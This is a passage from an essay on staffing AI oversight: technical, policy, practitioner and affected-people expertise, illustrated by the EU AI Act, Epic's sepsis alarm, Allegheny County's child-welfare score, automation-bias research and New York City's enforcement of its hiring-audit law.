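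Mittelsteadt's main example is a task force that Congress commissioned in 2020 to study a shared national resource for AI research, which would give researchers outside the large companies access to computing power and data. Congress required its 12 members to be technical experts. Their 104-page report included detailed plans for running the resource but only two paragraphs on the problem it was meant to solve. Whether the cost of computing keeps newcomers out of AI is a question for economists, and he says market research suggests it mostly doesn't.

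The example is weaker than it looks. Congress had asked the task force how to create the resource, so its members largely answered the question they were given. Legislators, not technologists, chose both the question and the members. An economist and a policy expert also assisted the task force, and Mittelsteadt does not say that it failed. His example supports a narrower complaint, that the people best placed to question the premise had only a supporting role.

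Generalists can do just as much damage by writing rules that nobody can apply to a real system. Mittelsteadt concedes that governments lack technical capacity, and cites the disastrous 2013 launch of Healthcare.gov, the US government's health insurance website. The AI Act provides more direct evidence. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study from March 2023, when the Act was still a draft, in which experts tried to sort 106 uses of AI into its risk classes and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. It is still unclear, for instance, whether an AI agent that trains a company's own staff counts as vocational training, which would make it high-risk. The Act also calls for overseers to be able to stop a high-risk system in a safe state, but there may be no such state once an agent has done something irreversible, such as sending a payment to a stranger.

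The classification problem is strong evidence for the reply, because trying the draft on real uses exposed the problem. The trouble with agents is weaker evidence, because the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before agents were in wide use, and engineers might not have foreseen them either. Technical people have also delayed the Act. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the system, largely because the technical standards were late. The body that writes those standards draws its members mostly from industry. Better drafting may not be enough either. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only delays the problem.

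The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. It changed its original figure after a public consultation, because some of the models it had used as examples came from non-commercial research groups and did not represent those the law was meant to cover. Setting the new figure took both technical knowledge of how much computing such models need and a legal view of whom the Act was meant to cover. These cases give little reason to put either group in charge, but good reason to try a draft rule on real systems before it becomes law.

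### What policy specialists add

A measure can be lawful and workable and still do more harm than good, so part of a policy specialist's job is to estimate who will pay for it and what they will get in return. Many companies adapt general-purpose models, and making all of them document a model they did not build would be expensive. The European Commission therefore treats a company as the developer of a modified model only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, even then the company generally has to document only its own changes. That spares most small firms the paperwork. But a little extra training can strip a model of its safeguards, so somebody had to weigh the savings against the gap in protection.

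Policy specialists also have to predict how companies will respond to a rule. A developer near the 10^25 threshold might train slightly less, switch to distillation, or keep its strongest model in-house and sell only what the model helps to produce. The Commission anticipated some of this, and its FAQ extends the Act to models used internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others. Companies can also influence a rule while officials are writing it. More than a thousand participants helped to draft the code of practice that shows developers how to comply with the rules on general-purpose models, and Gardhouse and colleagues report concerns that leading American developers had privileged access near the end. Twenty-four developers signed the code, while Meta refused. Officials learn what is practicable by consulting companies, but this also gives the companies a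 chance to weaken the rule, and it takes experience to judge whether a technical obstacle they cite is real.

Oversight must also answer to elected bodies. The Commission's original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. *AI Act* (2025), the European Parliament's timeline of the law, records that Parliament and the member states' governments, acting through the Council, added it. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure, but Parliament or the Council can block the change. Some American legislators have wanted to delegate more. Mittelsteadt quotes Representative Ted Lieu, who said that legislators lack the knowledge to set the rules and proposed an agency with "tech-savvy personnel". Such an agency could work out the details well, but legislators who do not understand what they are delegating may hand over political decisions along with technical ones. A policy adviser should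 be able to show them which decisions are political.

Governments have trouble hiring for these jobs too. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for legal and policy officers at the AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with roughly $199,000 to $290,000 in the European offices of leading AI companies. A plan to strengthen oversight by recruiting only engineers would not narrow that pay gap.

### Questions that no expert can settle

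Suppose the Commission considers raising the threshold to 10^26. Engineers can say which models would drop out of the class and what those models can do. Economists can estimate how much the developers of those models would save, and lawyers can say whether the Commission has the power to make the change. None of them can work out from their own discipline how many harmless models it is worth burdening to avoid missing one dangerous model, because reasonable people who agree on every fact could still give different answers.

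Other questions of this kind include who should bear a risk that profits someone else, how long people should wait for a useful medical system while others check it, and whether the state should use some systems at all, even if they work perfectly. Where to place the burden of proof is another, though it looks procedural. EU legislators decided that doubt should count against the company when they required developers above the line to show that their models do not belong in the class.

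When the law leaves these choices open, somebody still makes them. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the technical standard on accuracy under the AI Act sets out ways to measure accuracy but doesn't specify how accurate a system must be before it can be sold. In most cases, the Act also lets developers check their own compliance. So a company that wants to sell a system for sorting job applicants will usually be the first to decide how many applicants the system may wrongly reject.

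## What practitioners and affected people contribute

The people closest to a system often know about problems that testers miss because the problems are not in their data and they have no reason to ask. A company that tests its hiring system on past applications can count how often the software agrees with the employers' decisions, but it will miss an applicant who never managed to apply because the form rejected her foreign school certificate. Nurses know that colleagues type in a normal temperature when a form will not let them leave the box empty, so some of the readings the software uses were never taken. A caseworker may know that most of the claims the software flags turn out to be honest mistakes, and a benefit recipient may know that a word in the official letter has a different meaning in her dialect.

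### A sepsis alarm that hospitals checked for themselves

Hospitals have had trouble with a real alarm much like the imaginary one that missed patients on a single ward. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. The area under the curve was 0.63, which means that a patient who developed sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than one who did not. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported a substantially better result.

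Part of the difference came from the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who did not think Epic's analysis was wrong but considered its definition, based on billing codes, imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Hospitals assign those codes to charge for treatment, so they are a poor guide to when a patient began to deteriorate, which is what a doctor needs to know.

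Another likely reason was that the model used antibiotics as a predictor (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). An engineer looking only at the data would have had good reason to include them, because patients on antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis. But a doctor who has prescribed antibiotics already suspects an infection, so she learns little from an alarm triggered by her prescription.

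Epic released a revised model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues tested the revised model on 227,091 visits in four US health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it did better than the original in all four systems.

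Even so, how useful the alarm is depends on the hospital. To catch 60% of cases, one health system would have to sound it at a score of 14 and another at 37. The base rate, meaning the share of patients who develop sepsis at all, also matters. Take an alarm that catches 60% of cases and goes off wrongly for 12% of other patients, roughly as the new version did at Oregon Health & Science University. About 64 in every 1,000 patients in the study there developed sepsis. The alarm would catch 38 of them and go off for 112 others, so about one alert in four would be right. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, only about 18 in 1,000 developed it. The same alarm would catch 11 and go off for 118 others, and only about one alert in twelve would be right. (In practice MetroHealth did better, with one in five, because the model raised fewer false alarms there.)

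The new model's performance also depends on hospital routine. In the first hour of a visit, it cannot give a reliable score until a blood count comes back, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and process blood. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues left them out of the accuracy figures, as Epic recommends. An alarm set to catch 60% of the remaining sepsis patients would catch only about 42% of everyone with sepsis. An emergency department nurse could probably have predicted this problem, though not its size.

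The people who did these checks included doctors and data scientists, so the results don't show that clinical experience is better than statistics. Doctors could have told Epic what a useful warning looks like, but analysts were needed to show how far the model fell short. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the new alarm saves lives.

### Child-welfare screeners and the faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 a statistical tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for most reports, based on official records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

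For a time, a fault made the software read certain records as zero and miscalculate some families' scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. The fault provided a rare opportunity to study how workers respond to wrong scores, because it would be unethical to show them false scores about real children as an experiment.

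After the tool was introduced, the workers still investigated about 45% of reports, but their choices moved closer to its scores. They also used their own judgement. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the hotline workers had recognised real danger, although the social workers' decisions are also human judgements.

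They did less well when the score was too high. Except in the top range, they were about as likely to investigate a family with an inflated score as one with a correct score. When the tool wrongly labelled a case mandatory, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all cases with that label. The families they investigated in those cases may have gone through an unnecessary investigation.

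De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers heard the call themselves and could look up the original records, which gave them information that did not pass through the faulty software. They think it also helped that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is an open question whether someone who started the job later would have done as well.

The workers compensated for the fault case by case, apparently without identifying it. The tool showed only a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have noticed the zeros if it had shown the underlying data. They add that this detail might also have made workers less likely to check the original records.

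### What people on the receiving end notice

Nurses and hotline workers see a system from inside the institution that uses it. The people whom the system is used to serve or judge may notice other things, such as whether it interprets them correctly. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the organisation Humane Intelligence held a red-teaming exercise, in which participants try to make a model misbehave. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes it as the first multilingual and multicultural red-teaming exercise to focus on the Asia-Pacific region. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that it covered ten languages and nine countries and used a classification of cultural biases suited to the region.

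A tester who speaks only English can have a question translated into Thai, but may not realise that the answer repeats a stereotype any Thai reader would recognise. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* reports that the exercise produced data for building new benchmarks and pointed to problems that Singapore's government is now working on. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which introduces a safety test for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that models still handled culturally specific risks poorly, and often failed to distinguish merely sensitive material from material that is clearly safe or clearly harmful.

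The participants in Singapore's exercise knew their languages and societies, but they were testing models rather than living with the results of a decision. Someone whose benefits a system wrongly stopped would know less about models in general but more about that system, including how long it took to reach a person who could correct the mistake.

Tests omit some harms because they are hard to measure. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. At the National Academies workshop, Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that advocates who asked why the law left out disability were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. A deaf applicant whom the software marks down after a video interview may be quite sure that something went wrong, but she cannot know how many others had the same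 experience.

### What the EU AI Act requires of a reviewer

Many organisations try to bring this kind of knowledge into daily decisions by assigning somebody to review the system's outputs. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make that possible. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision, lists five things that the reviewer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

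- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when her own judgement or evidence should have overruled it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

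A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can exempt the police and border authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as hospitals and welfare offices, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities. These duties fall on the organisation rather than the reviewer, so a hospital that expects one exhausted nurse to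 check hundreds of alerts a night has to explain how it is giving that nurse the necessary support.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, amends many parts of the Act but leaves the wording of both articles unchanged. It postpones their application to systems for hiring or welfare until December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices until August 2028. The Commission may also limit Article 14 for some of those products if other EU law protects people at least as well.

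The amendments also weakened a broader duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that everyone operating AI systems for them knew enough about AI. Now they need only take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent and trained overseers, and this requirement is now more important for high-risk systems.

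### Four conditions for effective oversight

The Act calls for effective oversight but does not define it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, who come from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, proposed a definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They see reducing risk as the purpose of oversight, and their definition underlies the four requirements mentioned in the first section.

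The overseer needs causal power, meaning that her actions make a difference. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing software that recommends university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the developer. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a reviewer whose objections everyone ignores by default.

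The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about her situation. She should know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. That may include social or cultural knowledge, such as what a phrase in an application means where the applicant comes from. She can be unsure about a great deal as long as she knows enough to reduce the risk.

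Self-control means that an overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Lack of sleep or a badly designed job can take this away. Even a conscientious person's attention will wander if she watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles for hours while nothing happens.

The last condition is fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. As an extreme example of someone who lacks such intentions, Sterz and colleagues describe a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides high rankings for people of colour. A conflict of roles is probably more common. A personnel manager who must invite the best candidates and correct unfairness in the software may find that correcting it means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

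On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens, and if she also has fitting intentions, she is effective. An organisation that blames a reviewer who had no real power is therefore blaming the wrong person. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment suggesting that reviewers also feel less responsible when they lack power. Participants who oversaw drones without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash, than those who had one. Feeling responsible is not the same as overseeing well, but a reviewer who thinks she cannot affect the outcome has little reason to look closely.

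Sterz and colleagues reached their conditions by argument, not experiment, and deliberately did not specify how much knowledge or power is enough. Still, the conditions expose gaps in the Act. Article 14 contains almost nothing about intentions. It also requires that the reviewer can interpret the system's output but contains nothing about its input. In the sepsis cases, both real and imaginary, the problem was a blood result missing from the input.

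### Why reviewers often fail

Ben Green, whose work Sterz and colleagues summarise, analysed 41 policy documents from around the world. He found that they relied on human discretion, although there is little evidence that people can supervise AI systems well. Research has not shown that people and AI systems reliably make better decisions together than either would alone. Training reviewers, or showing them the system's confidence level, helps in some studies but not in others. Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on their oversight. Otherwise, having a reviewer may mainly make a flawed system look acceptable.

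Automation bias is a large part of the problem. It leads reviewers to miss problems because the system raised no alarm (omission errors) or to act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it (commission errors). The World Economic Forum cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors around 55% of the time, even though they could have checked information that would have shown what was wrong.

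When a system is usually correct, reviewers can reasonably turn their attention elsewhere, and a long run without trouble makes people careless, so laziness is not the main reason they miss mistakes. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 benefit decisions a day and the system gets 98 right. If she approves everything, 98 outcomes are right. If she works hard, catching both mistakes but wrongly overturning three good decisions, only 97 are right. But counting errors can mislead, because one family losing its income by mistake may matter more than three payments that should have stopped.

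Reviewers can also distrust a system too much, especially after seeing it make a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, and note that researchers have found it mostly when people make predictions, such as how students will perform. Automation bias has appeared mostly in tasks such as diagnosis, where people are trying to establish a fact.

Selective overrides can be discriminatory. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where the gap in jail rates between Black and white defendants grew after judges began to see risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black, so the human check made the outcome less equal. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable difference by race. A deployer can't know in advance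 which pattern will occur, so it has to count overrides by group.

Reviewers may also get worse with time. The World Economic Forum's article argues that people keep their expertise by practising, and that AI systems take over the practice. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI, rather than drafting her own, may lose her feel for what a contract has left out. As the system improves, she practises less and its remaining errors become harder to find. This is plausible, but the article doesn't measure any loss of skill in reviewers. It compares models' rising benchmark scores with those of human experts, which shows how good the models have become, not whether the experts have declined.

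### What seems to help

The Allegheny workers succeeded partly because they could get facts independently of the system. A reviewer who sees only the score, or only the system's summary of a file, has nothing to check it against. Direct access to patients, callers or original documents takes time, which the organisation often bought the system to save.

The order in which a reviewer sees information also matters. Someone who sees a high risk score first tends to notice the facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues suggest letting reviewers form their own view before they see the system's output. Making people think about a case for a while before they decide appears to partly reduce the effect, although they like the system less.

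Training works best when it is specific. People who encounter a system's errors in training can become better at spotting them later, but people who only hear a general warning about automation bias don't learn what to look for. Expertise in the task also helps, so a doctor who has diagnosed a disease many times is more likely to notice when the software misdiagnoses it.

Another approach is to give people fewer and better-chosen cases. In one design that Sterz and colleagues describe, the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set contains a single answer, the system uses it without human review. If it contains several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, people chose more accurately this way than when they had every option. But some of the unreviewed answers will be wrong.

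Hospitals have a similar problem with sepsis alerts. Staff using Epic's new model would face 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that develops within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but a large share of the rest were false. They suggest that a bedside nurse or a short team meeting could sort the real cases from the false alarms.

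Reviewers pay more attention when they expect to explain their decisions. But if they have to write a report only when they overrule the system, some will let a doubtful output stand. An organisation could ask reviewers to explain a random sample of all their decisions, including those where they agreed with the system.

The World Economic Forum's article recommends regular work without the system to prevent loss of skill, just as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. It also calls for proof that reviewers can override a system in practice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible checks, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist cannot show whether a reviewer catches errors. One way to test this is to mix files with known mistakes into her ordinary work, with safeguards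 so that no real patient is harmed, and count how many she finds.

### How social scientists turn experience into evidence

A reviewer who catches an error helps one person, but changing the system usually requires showing that the error is part of a pattern. Social scientists have methods for doing this.

Suppose benefit recipients complain that requests for documents arrive too late. A researcher might interview 15 of them and sit with the staff who open the post. She learns that the software sets the deadline when it creates each letter, but the office posts letters only once a week. She then checks 500 case files at random and finds that in 90 of them, or 18%, the letter went out less than three days before the deadline. An engineer can act on that figure, and a lawyer can use it. Without the interviews, she would not have known to compare the posting date with the deadline.

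Kenneth Holstein recommended this kind of exchange at the National Academies' workshop. Researchers use early observation and interviews to decide what to measure, then use larger counts to test whether a local finding holds elsewhere. The results raise new questions for interviews. He also wanted specialists in the work itself to help define success before anyone builds the tool. In the sepsis case, a doctor could have objected to billing codes at that stage.

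Oduro and Kneese describe autoethnography, in which researchers systematically study their own experience. A group at the University of Washington recorded its members' use of generative AI over several months to assess its accessibility, and found subtle prejudice against disabled people in some of the results. In participatory action research, members of a community help to design and carry out the study. Researchers and community organisations worked with the US housing department on large audits that exposed discrimination against Black home-buyers and tenants. In a typical audit, researchers send landlords pairs of people who differ in race but present the same income and history, then compare how the landlords treat them. Researchers could test tenant-screening software the same way. They can also ask users to donate their data, which helps when a company will not open its records.

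Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research told the workshop that people usually measure what is easy to measure rather than what matters most. She thought some information about a serious risk was far better than none. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind gave the example of chatbots' addictiveness, which is hard to measure but could do real harm. She suggested surveys, interviews and laboratory studies of people using the systems.

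### Few, unrepresentative or merely consulted

Whether officials need to hear from more than a handful of people out of thousands depends on what they want to learn. One nurse can reveal that a form accepts invented temperatures, because anyone can then check the form, but her account alone is not enough to estimate how often people enter them.

A little arithmetic makes the difference clear. If a fault affects a share p of recipients, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen participants has met it is:

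1 − (1 − p)^n

Small groups of participants are good at finding common faults but poor at finding rare ones. If a fault affects 10% of people, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 participants will report it. If it affects 1%, the chance is only 18%. Small groups are also nearly useless for estimating how common a fault is, which takes many more people. If 2 of the 20 report a fault, the true share of people affected could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

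The formula assumes that participants are chosen at random, but they rarely are. They tend to be people with spare time, confidence and a command of the official language, while those whom a system has harmed most may have dropped out. If none of the 20 belongs to the affected group, the chance of hearing about its problem may be close to zero. Researchers can pay participants, provide interpreters and look for people whose claims the system rejected. Official data can also leave out affected people. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis counted only patients for whom doctors ordered tests and antibiotics, so anyone whose sepsis went untreated could not appear as a missed case, however large the sample.

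Participants can also be wrong about causes or have interests of their own. Staff who fear for their jobs may exaggerate a tool's faults, and some may override it to feel needed. Their reports are still worth checking, just as a developer's test results are.

The complaint that organisations merely consult people is harder to answer because it is often true. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* argues that exercises like Singapore's provide authentic knowledge of local norms and could work in most countries. But participants who supply examples of harmful answers do not necessarily help decide which harms count or whether the government should use the model. Oduro and Kneese adopt a definition of public participation that includes influence over a system's design and use, with some power to decide. At the workshop, Givens proposed advisory councils of affected people, which would at least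 last longer than a single event.

Even with a better method of consultation, an organisation still has to grant that power. It can, for example, let participants choose one of the measures in a test, or promise to answer their objections in writing before the system goes into use. The recipients in the welfare example had sound knowledge and the research worked, but their letters will still arrive late if the office receives the figure of 18% and keeps posting them once a week.

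## Whether all three kinds are needed together

Whether an institution needs all three kinds of expertise depends partly on which step of oversight is failing. The welfare office that still posts its letters once a week needs somebody to change the schedule, rather than another researcher to report that the letters arrive late. But in an office that fixes every fault it hears about, one more person who notices faults could be very valuable. Some simple probability makes this easier to see.

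### A simple model of noticing and acting

The numbers in this model are invented for illustration. Suppose a hospital's technical staff have a 0.5 chance of noticing a given fault in an AI system, and its nurses have a 0.4 chance. Suppose also that the groups notice things independently, so a fault that the engineers miss is no harder for the nurses to spot than any other. Both groups miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.6, and the chance that at least one of them notices is:

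1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7

The hospital corrects a fault only if the people with authority act on it. If they act on 90% of the faults they hear about, the hospital corrects 63% of all its faults (0.7 × 0.9) with the nurses and 45% (0.5 × 0.9) without them. If they act on only 10%, it corrects 7% with the nurses and 5% without them. The nurses therefore add 18 corrected faults per 100 in the first case and 2 in the second.

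Legal and policy specialists mainly make an institution more likely to act, because they find the legal authority to order a change and make sure the order survives a challenge. They also notice some faults that others would miss, such as an unlawful use of patients' data.

How much the nurses add depends heavily on whether they find faults independently of the engineers. In a system with 100 faults, the engineers might find 50 and the nurses 40. If the groups are independent, the engineers will already have found about 20 of the nurses' 40, and the hospital learns of about 70 in all. If both groups rely on the same dashboard, the engineers may already have found everything the nurses find, and the total stays at 50. If the nurses find only faults that the engineers miss, the total is 90. A group with different blind spots can therefore be more useful than a more skilful group with the same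 ones. The hotline workers in Allegheny County heard the calls themselves, so they had different blind spots from the faulty software.

The model leaves out false alarms. If each group wrongly flags 10% of sound systems, the two together will wrongly flag about 19%, and someone has to check which faults are real. Larger groups also need more coordination. Many questions about AI systems are complex, and it is hard to show that an answer to them is right. *The more the merrier?*, a study of group decisions, found that large groups may not be preferable for problems of this kind.

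### When one weak step wastes the others

Chances multiply in the same way in a well-known economic model. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) describes production as a set of tasks, each with a risk of mistakes. The model is named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. As the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* explains, a firm in this model cannot replace one highly skilled worker with several less skilled ones.

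The five steps of oversight, from noticing a problem to checking the remedy, are much like Kremer's tasks. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, an institution completes all five for about 59% of faults. If one step succeeds only 10% of the time and the other four still succeed 90% of the time, the figure falls below 7%.

Kremer's model also predicts that workers who make few mistakes will end up working together, because careful work is worth more when colleagues don't spoil it. Similarly, improving one step of oversight helps more when the other steps are done well. Raising the chance that a noticed fault is acted on from 50% to 60% corrects 7 more faults in every 100 if colleagues notice 70 of them, but only 3 more if they notice 30. Governments do not reliably combine technical skill with the authority to act. For example, the US government's model-testing centre has the technical skill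 to test frontier models but no authority to make a developer change one.

The analogy is loose, since Kremer was explaining wages and output, and overseers can sometimes skip a step, as a hospital does when it switches off an alarm before anyone knows the cause. The analogy still helps separate two situations. When several groups do the same job, an institution that loses one of them gets worse but keeps working. If it loses the only people who can do a necessary job, everyone else's work may be wasted.

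### The claim that diversity beats ability

The widely cited paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) seems to make a stronger case for mixed teams. It reports a computer experiment and a theorem, which Hong and Page summed up as "diversity trumps ability".

The experiment used 2,000 points in a circle, each with a random value, and the task was to find the highest value. Each problem solver was a short program defined by three different numbers from 1 to 20. A solver with the numbers 4, 12 and 13 checks the point 4 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same for 12 places and 13, and repeats this until none of the three jumps leads to a higher value. In a group, the next solver starts where the last one got stuck. Hong and Page found that ten solvers chosen at random did better as a group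 than the ten best individual solvers out of 6,840.

One explanation is that the best solvers resemble one another. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* calls this expert homogeneity, and adds that members of a varied group are less likely to all get stuck at once or in the same place. The mathematician Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, repeated the experiment and published the jumps used by one group of the ten best solvers and one group of ten random solvers. Three of the best solvers had the jumps 6, 10 and 17, in different orders, so when one of them got stuck, the other two couldn't help. The ten best solvers had 10 different jumps among them, while the ten random solvers had 19 of the possible 20.

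Thompson's article is nonetheless a severe criticism, mainly of the theorem. The theorem assumes that no solver always succeeds alone, that wherever one solver gets stuck another can make progress, and that extra copies of the same solver add nothing. These assumptions almost immediately imply that the full set of solvers beats any number of copies of the best one. Thompson illustrates this with six solvers. Fifty random picks from the six will almost certainly include all of them, while the best fifty out of 10,000 picks will all be copies of the best solver. She concludes that the theorem has nothing to do with hiring, since an employer cannot hire fifty copies of the best applicant. She also found that the theorem was false as stated, because it also needed to assume that no two possible solutions have the same value.

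She attributes the experiment's result to randomness rather than diversity. When she assembled groups with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, they did worse than a typical random group. This point is weaker because the measure is poor. It treats a solver with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and another with 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although they get stuck in exactly the same places. A group can therefore score highly even when its members have the same blind spots.

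*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) goes further than Thompson and offers a rival theorem, "ability trumps diversity", based on what it describes as more realistic assumptions. A regulator can't use either theorem to decide whom to hire. The experiment still supports the modest point that a colleague who gets stuck in a different place is useful if he can improve on the work so far. In real institutions, colleagues often can't do this. For example, a benefit recipient can't take over a chemist's analysis where the chemist got stuck, though she may be able to take over a caseworker's.

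### New York City's hiring law

Two public bodies in New York City reviewed the same documents and reached very different results, which provides an unusual test of these ideas. The city's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, to publish a summary, and to tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the tool's selection rate for that group by its rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

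The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department found one problem in the published bias audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, though both were available.

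The fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, only partly supports the conclusion that the department lacked technical experts. (Their company sells advice on such audits, as DLA Piper does on the law, so both have an interest in employers taking the matter seriously.) The potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. A statistician would be the best person to notice that an auditor had used unsuitable data, and a lawyer could judge whether an auditor was independent. But any official who looks can see that a summary is missing from a website.

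The city already employed technologists with the missing expertise, but the department did not consult them. The comptroller's auditors, who usually examine how public bodies manage their money, found many more potential problems in the same documents, which suggests that time and a proper procedure would have helped a great deal. Nobody has established that all 17 of the problems they found were violations, and the department denies that there is evidence of widespread non-compliance. Even if half of them were not violations, the department would still have missed most of the rest.

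The department also learned little from applicants, because it relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of those calls never reached the department. In one case, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

In terms of the model, suppose 40% of applicants who meet a fault notice it and ring the helpline. If only a quarter of their calls get through, the department hears from 10% of the applicants who met a fault. Neither better statisticians nor more observant applicants would have increased the share of calls that got through.

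The law's scope also hides some faults. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Each employer first assesses whether the law covers its tool. If it decides the law does not, it publishes no audit for the department to review. Finding such employers takes investigators who know how recruiters actually use the software.

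The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to consult the technology office, train staff, track complaints, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It defended its reliance on complaints by citing limited resources. It declined to research why it received so few, to set up a process for finding violations by other means, or to investigate fully the potential violations the comptroller had found. So the department will have more expertise, but it may still not learn which cases need it.

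New York has since planned a more unified arrangement for the AI tools that its own agencies use. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that a separate review by the comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory of those tools and no formal process for handling the public's concerns. City law requires a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse the tools, assess their risks and create a route for complaints. The office was due by June 2026, but by September the city had budgeted for six posts and announced little else.

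### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare algorithm

Unlike New York's department, which failed to consult experts who were close at hand, Amsterdam consulted almost everybody, but its project was still cancelled. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, based on an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*.

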